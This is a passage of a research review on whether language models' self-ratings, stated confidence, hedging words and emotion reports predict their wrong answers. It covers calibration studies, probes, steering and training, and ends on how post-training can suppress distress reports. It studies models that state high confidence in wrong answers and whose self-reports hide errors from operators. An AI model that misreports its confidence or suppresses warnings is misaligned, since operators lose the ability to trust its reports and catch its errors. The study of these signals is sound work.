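The rating that best predicts wrong answers depends on the kind of task. Three other language models grouped the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. For factual knowledge, ratings of ability predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86 and confidence with 0.83, but effort with only 0.68. For tasks that require a procedure, such as debugging, effort was the best predictor at 0.77, compared with 0.68 for confidence.

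This makes sense because a long derivation that keeps going wrong takes more work, and each extra step is another chance for error, while recalling the wrong television station takes no more work than recalling the right one. Combining all seven ratings also helped more with reasoning, raising AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69 on mathematical tasks but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on pure recall.

The high scores for recall call for caution, however, because a rating can score well on this group by distinguishing questions about chemical elements from questions about obscure facts. The group has only three tasks. Two are about the periodic table, and models averaged 93% on one of them. The third consists of obscure facts, and GPT 5.2 mini got 22% on it.

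A separate analysis addresses this problem by calculating AUROC within each task. The best rating for each model and task still averaged higher on recall (about 0.77) than on common-sense questions (about 0.64). These figures use whichever of the seven ratings did best, so a user who has to choose one in advance should expect a lower AUROC. They are also well below the figures for mixed tasks, which raises the main doubt about the study.

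### How much is only difficulty

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared effort and ability ratings with more elaborate ways of eliciting confidence, using five representative tasks and four models. A plain ability rating reached an AUROC of 0.89 for both GPT 5.2 mini and Claude, as good as or better than the elaborate methods. But accuracy on those five tasks ranges from 4% on the pronunciation of characters to 89% on cause and effect. If every question were simply scored by the models' average accuracy on its task, the AUROC over the five tasks would be about 0.80, even though the scores would be identical for right and wrong answers within a task.

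The researchers knew that surface features might explain their results, and they checked two of them. The first was length. Models reported more effort after longer prompts, with a correlation of 0.29 on the standard tasks, and long questions may simply be harder. The second was difficulty. They asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to look at each question and rate how hard it would be for a language model and for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating added to a prediction that already used the lengths, or already used the two difficulty ratings:

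| Rating | Added to length, standard | Added to length, hard | Added to difficulty, standard | Added to difficulty, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Understanding | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Goal relevance | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Self-esteem | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
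| Pleasantness | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Length clearly doesn't account for the ratings' value. Difficulty accounts for most of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value, and in the sense of statistical significance this is fair: on the standard tasks, effort, ability and confidence each remained significant in most models. But with thousands of questions even a tiny contribution can be significant. What effort adds falls from 0.088 to 0.008, and its lead over confidence disappears. (The two columns start from different predictions, so the comparison is rough.)

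The difficulty check also bears on where the ratings come from. Opus was given only the question, without the answer or the model's activations, and its ratings still captured most of the predictive information in the model's own ratings. This is close to what the role-play account predicts. It doesn't show that the models lack privileged access as Song and colleagues defined it, because their test allows the outsider no more computation than the model itself, and Opus is far larger than most of the models tested. A small model can rate its effort in a few extra tokens, while getting a second opinion from Opus takes much more computation.

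Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models report less effort on the same standard tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 between size and reported effort. This suggests that reported effort reflects more than the question, since a fixed property of the question would be the same for every model. But a model might give lower ratings throughout even if those ratings don't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

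Among the affective ratings, goal relevance was the best predictor of wrong answers. On the hard tasks, combining it with difficulty ratings improved predictions as much as combining effort with them did. This may be because the model has to say whether solving the task helped or hindered its goals. Since its goal was presumably to solve the task, the question is close to asking whether it succeeded. Pleasantness, which is least related to success, improved predictions the least.

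### Rating first, then deciding whether to answer

The models gave all of these ratings after answering. In a further experiment, six models rated themselves before answering and could then decline. The researchers used the hard tasks and tested ratings of confidence, effort and ability, first separately and then together. They did not test pleasantness, self-esteem or goal relevance, so the experiment does not show whether reflecting on a feeling would help a model decide when to decline.

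Claude got 28.2% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline questions but wasn't told to reflect first, it got 32.2% of the ones it answered right. This rose to 35.2% when it reflected on its confidence, 37.4% when it reflected on its ability, 39.4% when it reflected on its effort, and 41.5% when it reflected on all three.

The last figure may be too high. The paper gives Claude's abstention rate and accuracy for each task. Weighted by the number of questions, these reproduce the other results to within about half a point but give only about 37% for the three ratings together. Unusable replies might explain the difference. If they don't, reflecting on effort alone was the better instruction.

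On the obscure facts, Claude's accuracy was 21.7% when it had to answer, 43.8% when it could decline, and 49.4% when it also reflected on all three. On the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it declined almost half, and its accuracy on the rest fell from 4.1% to 2.0%. So it recognised that it usually gets such questions wrong, but not which few it could solve. Declining them still raises its overall accuracy, because it removes many wrong answers from the total.

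Other models gained less. GPT 5.2 mini improved from 38.5% to 45.8%, nearly all of it from being allowed to decline questions. Gemini barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.2%, because it seldom declined. Its effort ratings still ranked the questions by likely error better than its confidence ratings did, so an operator could have used them to flag answers that were likely to be wrong.

### General beliefs about oneself

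A mood is usually more general than a rating of effort on one problem. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with whatever comes up, is similarly general. Psychologists measure it with a standard questionnaire, the General Self-Efficacy Scale, in which people rate ten statements from 1 to 4. One statement is about staying calm in difficult situations by trusting one's ability to cope. The average adult scores about 29.6 out of 40.

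Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave this scale to ten models in four conditions: with no task, after three mathematics questions, after three common-sense questions, and after three summaries. Over three repetitions, 95% of the ratings were identical. Scores differed widely between models. Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.

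Yet both models, like the other eight, answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly, so only the summaries can test whether low scores go with errors. Grok 4, the highest-scoring model, was one of two that left out details when summarizing a non-medical text, while most of the other models' mistakes were in summaries of a medical note. Three summaries per model are too few to show that the scale is useless. But if a model scores 31 after every task, its score can't help anyone decide which of its answers to check.

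The scores seem to reflect how a model presents itself more than how well it works. Almost every model gave its lowest rating to a statement about getting its own way against opposition, and the statement with the highest average rating was about being able to find several solutions to a problem, as one might expect from a polite assistant. Jackson and colleagues also found that models with higher scores explained them in more assertive and human-like language, while those with lower scores tended to point out that they were programs. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gave itself the minimum score of 10 when it had no task and 30 after the mathematics.

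General self-descriptions have the same weakness in people. Broad personality traits, such as conscientiousness, predict any particular action rather weakly. Asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing in a specific situation works considerably better. Similarly, within a single conversation, a language model's stated intentions match its later behaviour about as well as people's do, but its ratings on a standard personality questionnaire do not. When the question and the behaviour come in separate conversations, stated intentions still match behaviour for habits fixed by training, such as implicit bias, but not for flattery, which depends heavily on what the user has just said.

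A report of feeling calm is more like the personality questionnaire, because it could reflect the subject, the user's tone, the model's usual manner or the quality of the answer, and a reader can't tell which. The answer to "How likely is it that this function handles an empty list?" has fewer possible explanations. The analogy is limited, though, because flattery and bias concern what a model chooses to do, and a model may intend to give the right date for a battle but lack the information.

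A model's rating of how hard a question is for someone else can be a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than twenty models to rate the difficulty of exam questions for students, and then had the models answer the questions themselves. The ratings predicted the models' own mistakes hardly better than chance. The models could see the correct answer when they rated each question, so they had no failed attempt to report. They also found different questions hard, and many that students struggled with were trivial for the models.

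This seems to conflict with the success of Opus's difficulty ratings, which included a rating of how hard a question would be for college graduates. The mixture of tasks probably explains the difference. Over 38 tasks, a difficulty rating can score well by separating chess problems from questions about everyday causes. Li and colleagues compared questions from the same kind of exam, which are much harder to separate this way.

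### A trained feeling of knowing

People who can't produce a name often feel sure they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. In 1993 Asher Koriat proposed that people infer whether the memory is there from how much related material comes to mind, rather than looking it up directly. This explains why the feeling is usually right, since people recall more about things they know, and why it can be strong even when the material is wrong.

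Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained a model to make a similar judgement. Despite the name, it is a competence report, and they claim no experience behind it. The model reads a question, and before it answers they ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" The score comes from the probabilities of the two replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

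They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts from a trivia collection and saved copies during training, each of which could answer a different set of questions. They then trained the judgement to match what each copy could answer, and finally rewarded the model jointly for judging and answering well. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of J was 0.69 for the original model and 0.81 after the full procedure. Training on the new facts alone reduced it to 0.52.

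So a model can learn to give a fairly good warning about its own recall. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the model still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it went on to get wrong. To see what drives the score in such cases, Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions for which all sixteen sampled answers were wrong, and sorted them by how often the model repeated its most common wrong answer. The average J was 0.41 when that answer made up less than a fifth of the samples, and 0.81 when it made up more than four fifths.

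Every answer was wrong, so the score was tracking consistency. The correlation is moderate, at 0.24, and the top group has only 31 questions, but those questions should worry an operator most. The usual check, which samples several answers and compares them, also misses errors that a model repeats every time, and here the model rated those errors highest.

A second experiment added text before the question. Unrelated words cut the average J from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Related sentences containing false information raised J to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.7%. Koriat's account predicts this pattern, because related material makes the answer feel available whether or not the material is true. Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on the untrained model, so this sensitivity may have come from the training or existed before it.

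For mathematics, the model's judgement improved as it worked. On 440 problems, the judgement's AUROC was 0.60 when the model had seen only the question, 0.74 when it had also seen three quarters of its reasoning, and 0.91 when it had seen all of it. The model can inspect its reasoning for signs of error, such as a contradiction or a step that led nowhere, but it has no such signs to inspect when it easily recalls a wrong fact.

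### The word nobody has scored

The simplest affective label is an emotion word that the model chooses for itself, such as "calm" or "frustrated", but none of the studies discussed so far has measured whether such a word predicts a wrong answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came closest, because their prompt also asks what the model felt. They have descriptions in words for answers to all 38 tasks and a record of which answers were wrong, but they did not analyse the descriptions. The poor results for pleasantness and self-esteem are only indirect evidence about emotion words.

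A word describing a feeling could predict wrong answers better than a number from 1 to 10, because models that rate nearly everything as a 7 might still distinguish "curious" from "uneasy". It could also predict them less well if a model writes "engaged and focused" after every task, much as some models in the self-efficacy study gave the same score whatever they had done.

The data would allow a fairly simple test. Researchers could group the words, calculate AUROC within each task, and check whether the words improve predictions based on stated confidence and another model's rating of the question's difficulty. They would also have to separate feelings from statements of doubt. A description such as "I felt uneasy because I wasn't sure about the last step" may well predict an error, but the stated doubt is the useful part, rather than the unease.

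## Whether stated confidence reflects the model's internal uncertainty

Hardly anyone has tested whether models that report feeling calm are more likely to be right, but researchers have spent four years studying whether stated confidence, such as "90% sure", matches accuracy. Emotional reports would have to predict accuracy about as well as stated confidence does to be worth collecting, and the weaknesses of stated confidence suggest where emotional reports are likely to fail.

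### From 2022 to the models of 2026

According to *ConfidenceBench*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Lin and colleagues (2022) showed that models can give well-calibrated confidence when asked in the right way. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a post-trained chatbot's written confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. But Cacioli (2026) notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that Tian and colleagues still saw overconfidence when they simply asked for a number. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were often overconfident, though more capable models were less so.

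Newer models have improved unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. On these, models sensibly state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options. GPT-5's overall Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the study, scored 0.367, almost twice as bad as blind guessing. Nearly all of its confidence ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%.

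How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends as much on the kind of question as on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on proof tasks. *MSQA* (2026), which used short factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports errors of 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models in that test were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%.

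*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested more recent models. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence.

An operator can learn to treat a stated confidence of 98% as 82%, but this doesn't help find which answers are wrong. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers, and about 22 of those 118 were wrong. Four of the other five were also wrong, so checking only the answers below 90% would have caught just four of about 26 mistakes.

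### Three measures of doubt

Token probabilities are the easiest internal measure to obtain, since the model computes them anyway, but researchers combine them in different ways. Multiplying them gave 0.68 for the three-token station name in the earlier example. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages them instead, which would give 0.88 for the same name. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares six scores, including how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary and the gap in probability between the top two tokens.

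These probabilities can reflect more than the difficulty of the question. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast. At each level of difficulty, they made many images that differed only in irrelevant details. Among equally difficult images, the model was more likely to be right when its chosen answer had a larger lead in probability. On the easiest images, the lead was large when the model was right and especially small when it was wrong. An ideal observer working from noisy evidence would show the same pattern. In complex visual reasoning, the lead still predicted right answers, but the full pattern disappeared.

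To turn agreement among repeated answers into a single score, researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group *k*. If all ten answers name the same station, the entropy is zero. If seven name one station and three name another, it is 0.61.

A probe for correctness must be trained on the model's activations for answers already marked right or wrong. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time. But a probe may pick up features of the question instead of doubt about the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested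 probes trained to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a simple program that used only the words of the question.

The three measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty. If an answer can be worded in several ways, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", each wording gets a lower token probability, but the answers still agree in meaning. After a long worked solution, the final number may be almost certain given the preceding lines, even though a fresh attempt would produce a different number. If the model makes the same mistake every time, only a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong has much chance of detecting it.

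Stated confidence differs from all the other measures. In *Measurement Validity*, its correlation with the probe and with agreement was only 0.086, while those two correlated moderately with each other. On the 842 questions with all three measures, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and the probe's resolution was between the two.

Three other studies compared AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right. Cacioli tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on trivia. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four larger models on two sets of questions. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on a mix of factual and math questions.

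| Model, answering without written reasoning | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Probe | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 | – |
| Four larger models | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 0.56 | – | – | 0.88 |

In each study, an internal measure did better than the model's stated confidence. However, measuring agreement in the DeepSeek test took about fourteen times as many tokens as asking the model for a confidence number.

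### A rating stored before anyone asks

The stated confidence may do worse because the model makes it up when asked, without having already assessed its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They gave the model a trivia question and its own answer, then a line break, then instructions for rating its confidence. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If those activations affect the rating, the model must have formed some assessment before it read the instructions.

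Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had much less effect, so the line-break activations seem to carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

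Kumaran and colleagues also blocked information from passing between parts of the text. When they stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. When they stopped it from drawing on the line break, the rating changed in about 21%. These effects are partial, and the researchers accept that the model may also use other routes. The main pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in a reasoning model called Magistral.

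The stored assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six scores based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence was slightly less accurate than average token probability in this model, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

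Kumaran's later study suggests that stated confidence may also reflect whether a model would give its answer to a user. After a model had answered and rated its confidence, the researchers showed it the answer in a separate prompt and asked whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

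This difference could arise even if stated confidence measured only the chance of being right. If a model withheld every answer it rated below some threshold, its ratings would closely predict its choices, even though many of its low-rated answers would be right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probabilities. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

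So "90% sure" may partly mean that the model is ready to stand by its answer. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a probe at the line break predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. But token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the model's evidence, especially in reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over a long text. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

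### Two directions at right angles

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this gap in the geometry of a model's activations. They asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for an answer to a problem, a rating of how likely they were to solve it, or both.

The researchers trained a probe on the answer-only prompts to predict how many of 50 attempts at each question the model would get right. In the Qwen model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the stated confidence from the rating-only prompts. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly at right angles.

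Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so this is roughly what we would expect if the two quantities were unrelated. Comparing one pair of directions might miss a more complicated overlap, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

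Right angles do not prove that the two readings are unrelated, however. Height and shoe size are at right angles on a chart, but tall people still tend to have large feet. For two probe directions *w*₁ and *w*₂, the covariance of the readings is

cov(*w*₁ · *h*, *w*₂ · *h*) = *w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂

where Σ describes how the activations *h* vary together across questions. This can be large even when *w*₁ and *w*₂ are perpendicular. The stated numbers themselves are more direct evidence of a gap. On mathematics problems they missed the models' accuracy by an average of 20 to 40 percentage points per question.

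Miao and Ungar also used a single prompt to have the model both solve a problem and rate itself. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy then pointed against each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63, whereas the cosine had reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for engagement with it. But their combined prompt puts the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of its solution. Written reasoning therefore can't be the cause, although the instruction to solve the problem might be.

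Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they used the probe's reading to set a target and steered the model along the confidence direction by the amount that should make it state that target. Calibration error on mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction, but the reductions are about 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4 times. The average error on individual questions also fell, to between 9 and 12 points, so steering did more than shift every stated confidence by the same amount.

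This is good evidence that the model contained information about its likely errors and that its stated confidence can be made to track that information. It is less useful as a warning system, because anyone who can read the probe doesn't need the model to report the same result. The probe is also read before the model answers, so it can separate hard questions from easy ones but can't tell which attempts at the same question will succeed.

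### Training the number

Most users can't steer a model, so training it to state what its activations already contain would be more convenient. Cacioli tried this with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, which stated close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli set a confidence target for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most frequent answer and state the target as its confidence.

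Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 50%. To avoid teaching the model mistakes, the plan excluded every question on which its most frequent answer was wrong. That removed 893 questions, including most of those with low targets, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time.

In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli kept those questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from practice with the format. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. The trained model stated almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%, and its answers were right 77% and 22% of the time, respectively.

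Cacioli describes the target as the model's consistency with itself, but the target is based on the number of correct answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent, yet its target would be 5%. The training therefore taught the model to predict its accuracy, which is more useful to an operator but differs from faithfully reporting its own uncertainty.

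Reinforcement learning runs into a similar shortage of low figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Suppose a model gets a reward for being right, minus the Brier penalty (*c* − *z*)². For each possible figure *i*, the push that training gives is

π_i × (u_i − J)

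where π_i is how often the model already states that figure, u_i is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average over all figures. If the model states 30% once in a thousand times, training barely increases its use, even when 30% is the right figure. Calibration error fell during this training, but AUROC did not improve. Both improved when the researchers first trained the model on an equal number of examples for each level of confidence.

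*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaces the confidence stated in a model's own reasoning with a probe's reading, then trains a model on the edited text. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training turned most of the confident errors into errors with low stated confidence. The change appeared mainly in the model's late layers, which suggests that training improved how the model turns an existing signal into a written number more than it improved the signal itself.

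### Hedging in words

People rarely see a percentage in ordinary conversation. They see "it's definitely" or "I think", and these phrases are closer to "calm" than a number is. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat honest self-description in general as a matter of consistency between what a model reports about itself and what it does. For hedging, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's reasoning as

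faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

D is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how decisive the wording sounds, and C is the answering model's internal confidence. If the answering model writes "it's definitely this station" (D = 0.95) but names that station in only four of ten attempts (C = 0.4), the answer scores 0.45.

The score needs a baseline for wording that is unrelated to internal confidence. Suppose a model's internal confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always sounds certain, its average score is 0.5, which is why 0.5 can serve as that baseline. But a model that always hedges at the midpoint of the scale averages 0.75, and its wording is just as uninformative. If internal confidence varies over a narrower range, a model with a constant tone can score even higher.

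Gani and colleagues report average scores between 0.66 and 0.78 for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, and call this moderate. A model that always hedged to the same degree might score as well. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is more informative, but it depends heavily on how internal confidence is measured. Over whole pieces of reasoning, the correlation averaged 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities and 0.10 with one based on agreement among resampled steps.

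Question difficulty had a limited effect on how decisive the answers sounded. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 63% of olympiad mathematics problems right and 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. More hesitation isn't always an improvement. After a Llama model was trained on long reasoning texts, its decisiveness on graduate-level science questions dropped from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence stayed high. It had learned to write in a doubtful style, and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

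A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 80% sure, an operator could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They defined the meaning of a phrase as the model's average internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used that phrase. They measured internal confidence by how much the model's repeated answers agreed.

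The confidence level each phrase conveyed was fairly stable within a dataset, differing from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different dataset, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. In most models, the same phrase also corresponded to higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so an operator who learned what "probably" meant on easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones.

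Different phrases also had similar meanings. Models did seem to rank them consistently across datasets, with correlations of up to 0.90, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without the no-hedge case, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but held steady for one small Qwen model. Whether a model hedges may therefore be more informative than which hedge it uses.

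### Considering other answers first

Xiong and colleagues observed that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, a different answer with 95%. The two figures can't both be right, and the model could have detected the conflict by considering the second answer before rating the first. Podolak and Verma tested whether doing so helps. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B and controlled how long it reasoned before answering and stating its confidence. If it stopped too early, they added "Wait" and had it continue.

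AUROC rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 53%. This is close to the AUROC of 0.89 for agreement among ten sampled answers, which used a similar number of tokens. On mathematics problems, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to match agreement among samples, but this result is harder to interpret because reasoning also improved the answers.

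A separate model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidences. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek's confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down, which fits their results well. They also conclude that DeepSeek has no internal signal of doubt, but this goes too far. Its AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is better than chance, and the line-break experiments found a stored assessment in other models. It seems more likely that the stored signal only weakly influences the stated confidence, and that writing out alternatives puts the doubt into text, where the model can use it.

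An outside reader can recover the model's confidence just as easily as the model can, so it does not count as privileged access by the standard that Song and colleagues set for introspection. This matters little for catching errors, because the operator gets a better warning whether or not the model is introspecting, using a few hundred tokens.

### From numbers to emotion words

A model's activations can contain information that does not appear in what it writes, which makes emotional self-reports that don't track accuracy harder to interpret. If a model says it is "calm" as often when it is wrong as when it is right, its activations may still have contained information about its errors that the self-report didn't reflect.

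There is much better evidence that a model's earlier state affects its reported confidence than that it affects its reported happiness. In Gemma, changing the model's state before asking for a confidence rating changed the rating. When Martorell and Bianchi did something similar with happiness in a small Llama model, the rating barely changed. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ.

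Liu and Cohan's method would work on emotion words with little change. Researchers could calculate a model's average internal confidence when it writes "calm", "curious" or "frustrated", and check whether ranking the words by confidence gives the same order on different tasks. If emotion words behave like hedges, the confidence each word indicates will shift between tasks, and the useful distinction will be between answers that show some unease and answers that show none.

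Training could also make an emotion word predict errors. Cacioli's second model in effect used two labels, 5% and 95%. If the same training had taught it to write "uneasy" for 5% and "calm" for 95% in the same cases, the AUROC would still be 0.774, because AUROC depends only on the order of the labels. An operator could use such a label, but its value would come from the graded answers used in training, not from the emotional wording.

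## How training, wording and framing change what a model reports

Developers could train a model to use an emotion word when it is likely to be wrong, but ordinary post-training rewards the replies people want from an assistant, and few people want one that complains. If this training changes how readily a model reports distress, an operator who treats distress as a sign of error may learn more about the developer's preferences than about whether the answer is right.

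### What post-training adds and suppresses

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that post-training shapes a model's self-description in two ways. Persona installation teaches the model to describe itself as warm, absorbed in what it does and finding meaning in it. Attribution gating teaches it not to claim distress, loss of control, personal flaws or dubious ambitions. A gated model can still write about these states, but it attributes them to other people.

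The theory grew out of an earlier study, in which 50 models answered 45 psychological questionnaires written for people. A single factor, how far a model presents itself as having experiences, accounted for 47% of the differences between models. A reanalysis split this factor in two, and the researchers built a new questionnaire to test the split. It has 24 statements about the permitted inner life, such as "Even little things can make me happy", and 24 about distress and the other gated claims, such as "I find it hard to relax". Models respond to each statement in a separate conversation, and the researchers rescale agreement from 0 to 1.

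Researchers gave the questionnaire to 206 open models and had usable scores from before and after post-training for 67 of them. The warmth score rose in 62 of the 67. The average change across all 67 was an increase of 0.20, and the average was positive for each of the 11 organisations that made the models. Some of the rise may come from a difference in format. Models don't follow chat instructions before post-training, so the researchers forced them to reply with a number on the scale, while most of the post-trained models replied freely in a chat.

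Post-training raised some models' distress scores and lowered others', with changes ranging from −0.39 to +0.41 and averaging +0.04. After post-training, larger models tended to report less distress. The correlation between size and score was −0.42, compared with +0.11 before post-training. The same trend appeared in 11 of 14 groups of post-trained models from the same series and generation that differed only in size. Plisiecki and colleagues had not planned to test this relationship and want it confirmed in new models.

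In the sharpest case, the distress score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training. The score of the previous generation's 30-billion-parameter model rose, so operators can't assume that a new version will report distress as readily as the old one.

The evidence that models withhold these claims comes from 41 assistants that answered both as themselves and as a typical person. The quarter with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress statements at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a simulated person. For the highest-scoring quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. The low-scoring models could therefore produce the higher answers, but their lower ones may still be accurate, since a program may have no trouble relaxing. Plisiecki and colleagues leave open whether withholding these claims changes anything beyond the self-report.

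### How suppression removes warnings

The questionnaire covers general tendencies, and the study did not count errors. But if the same suppression affects what a model reports after a task, we can infer how it would affect the warning.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. It reports distress after 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Training then removes nine out of ten of these reports, regardless of whether the answer was right:

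| | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 120 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Right answers with a warning | 70 of 700 | 7 of 700 |
| Share of warnings that point to an error | 63% | 63% |
| Error rate among answers without a warning | 22% | 29% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Each remaining warning is as likely to be right as before, so an operator who checked only the flagged answers would notice nothing wrong. But 288 of the 300 errors now come without a warning, and the error rate among unflagged answers is almost as high as the 30% the operator would see with no warnings. If the model made twice as many mistakes, it would still flag only 4% of them.

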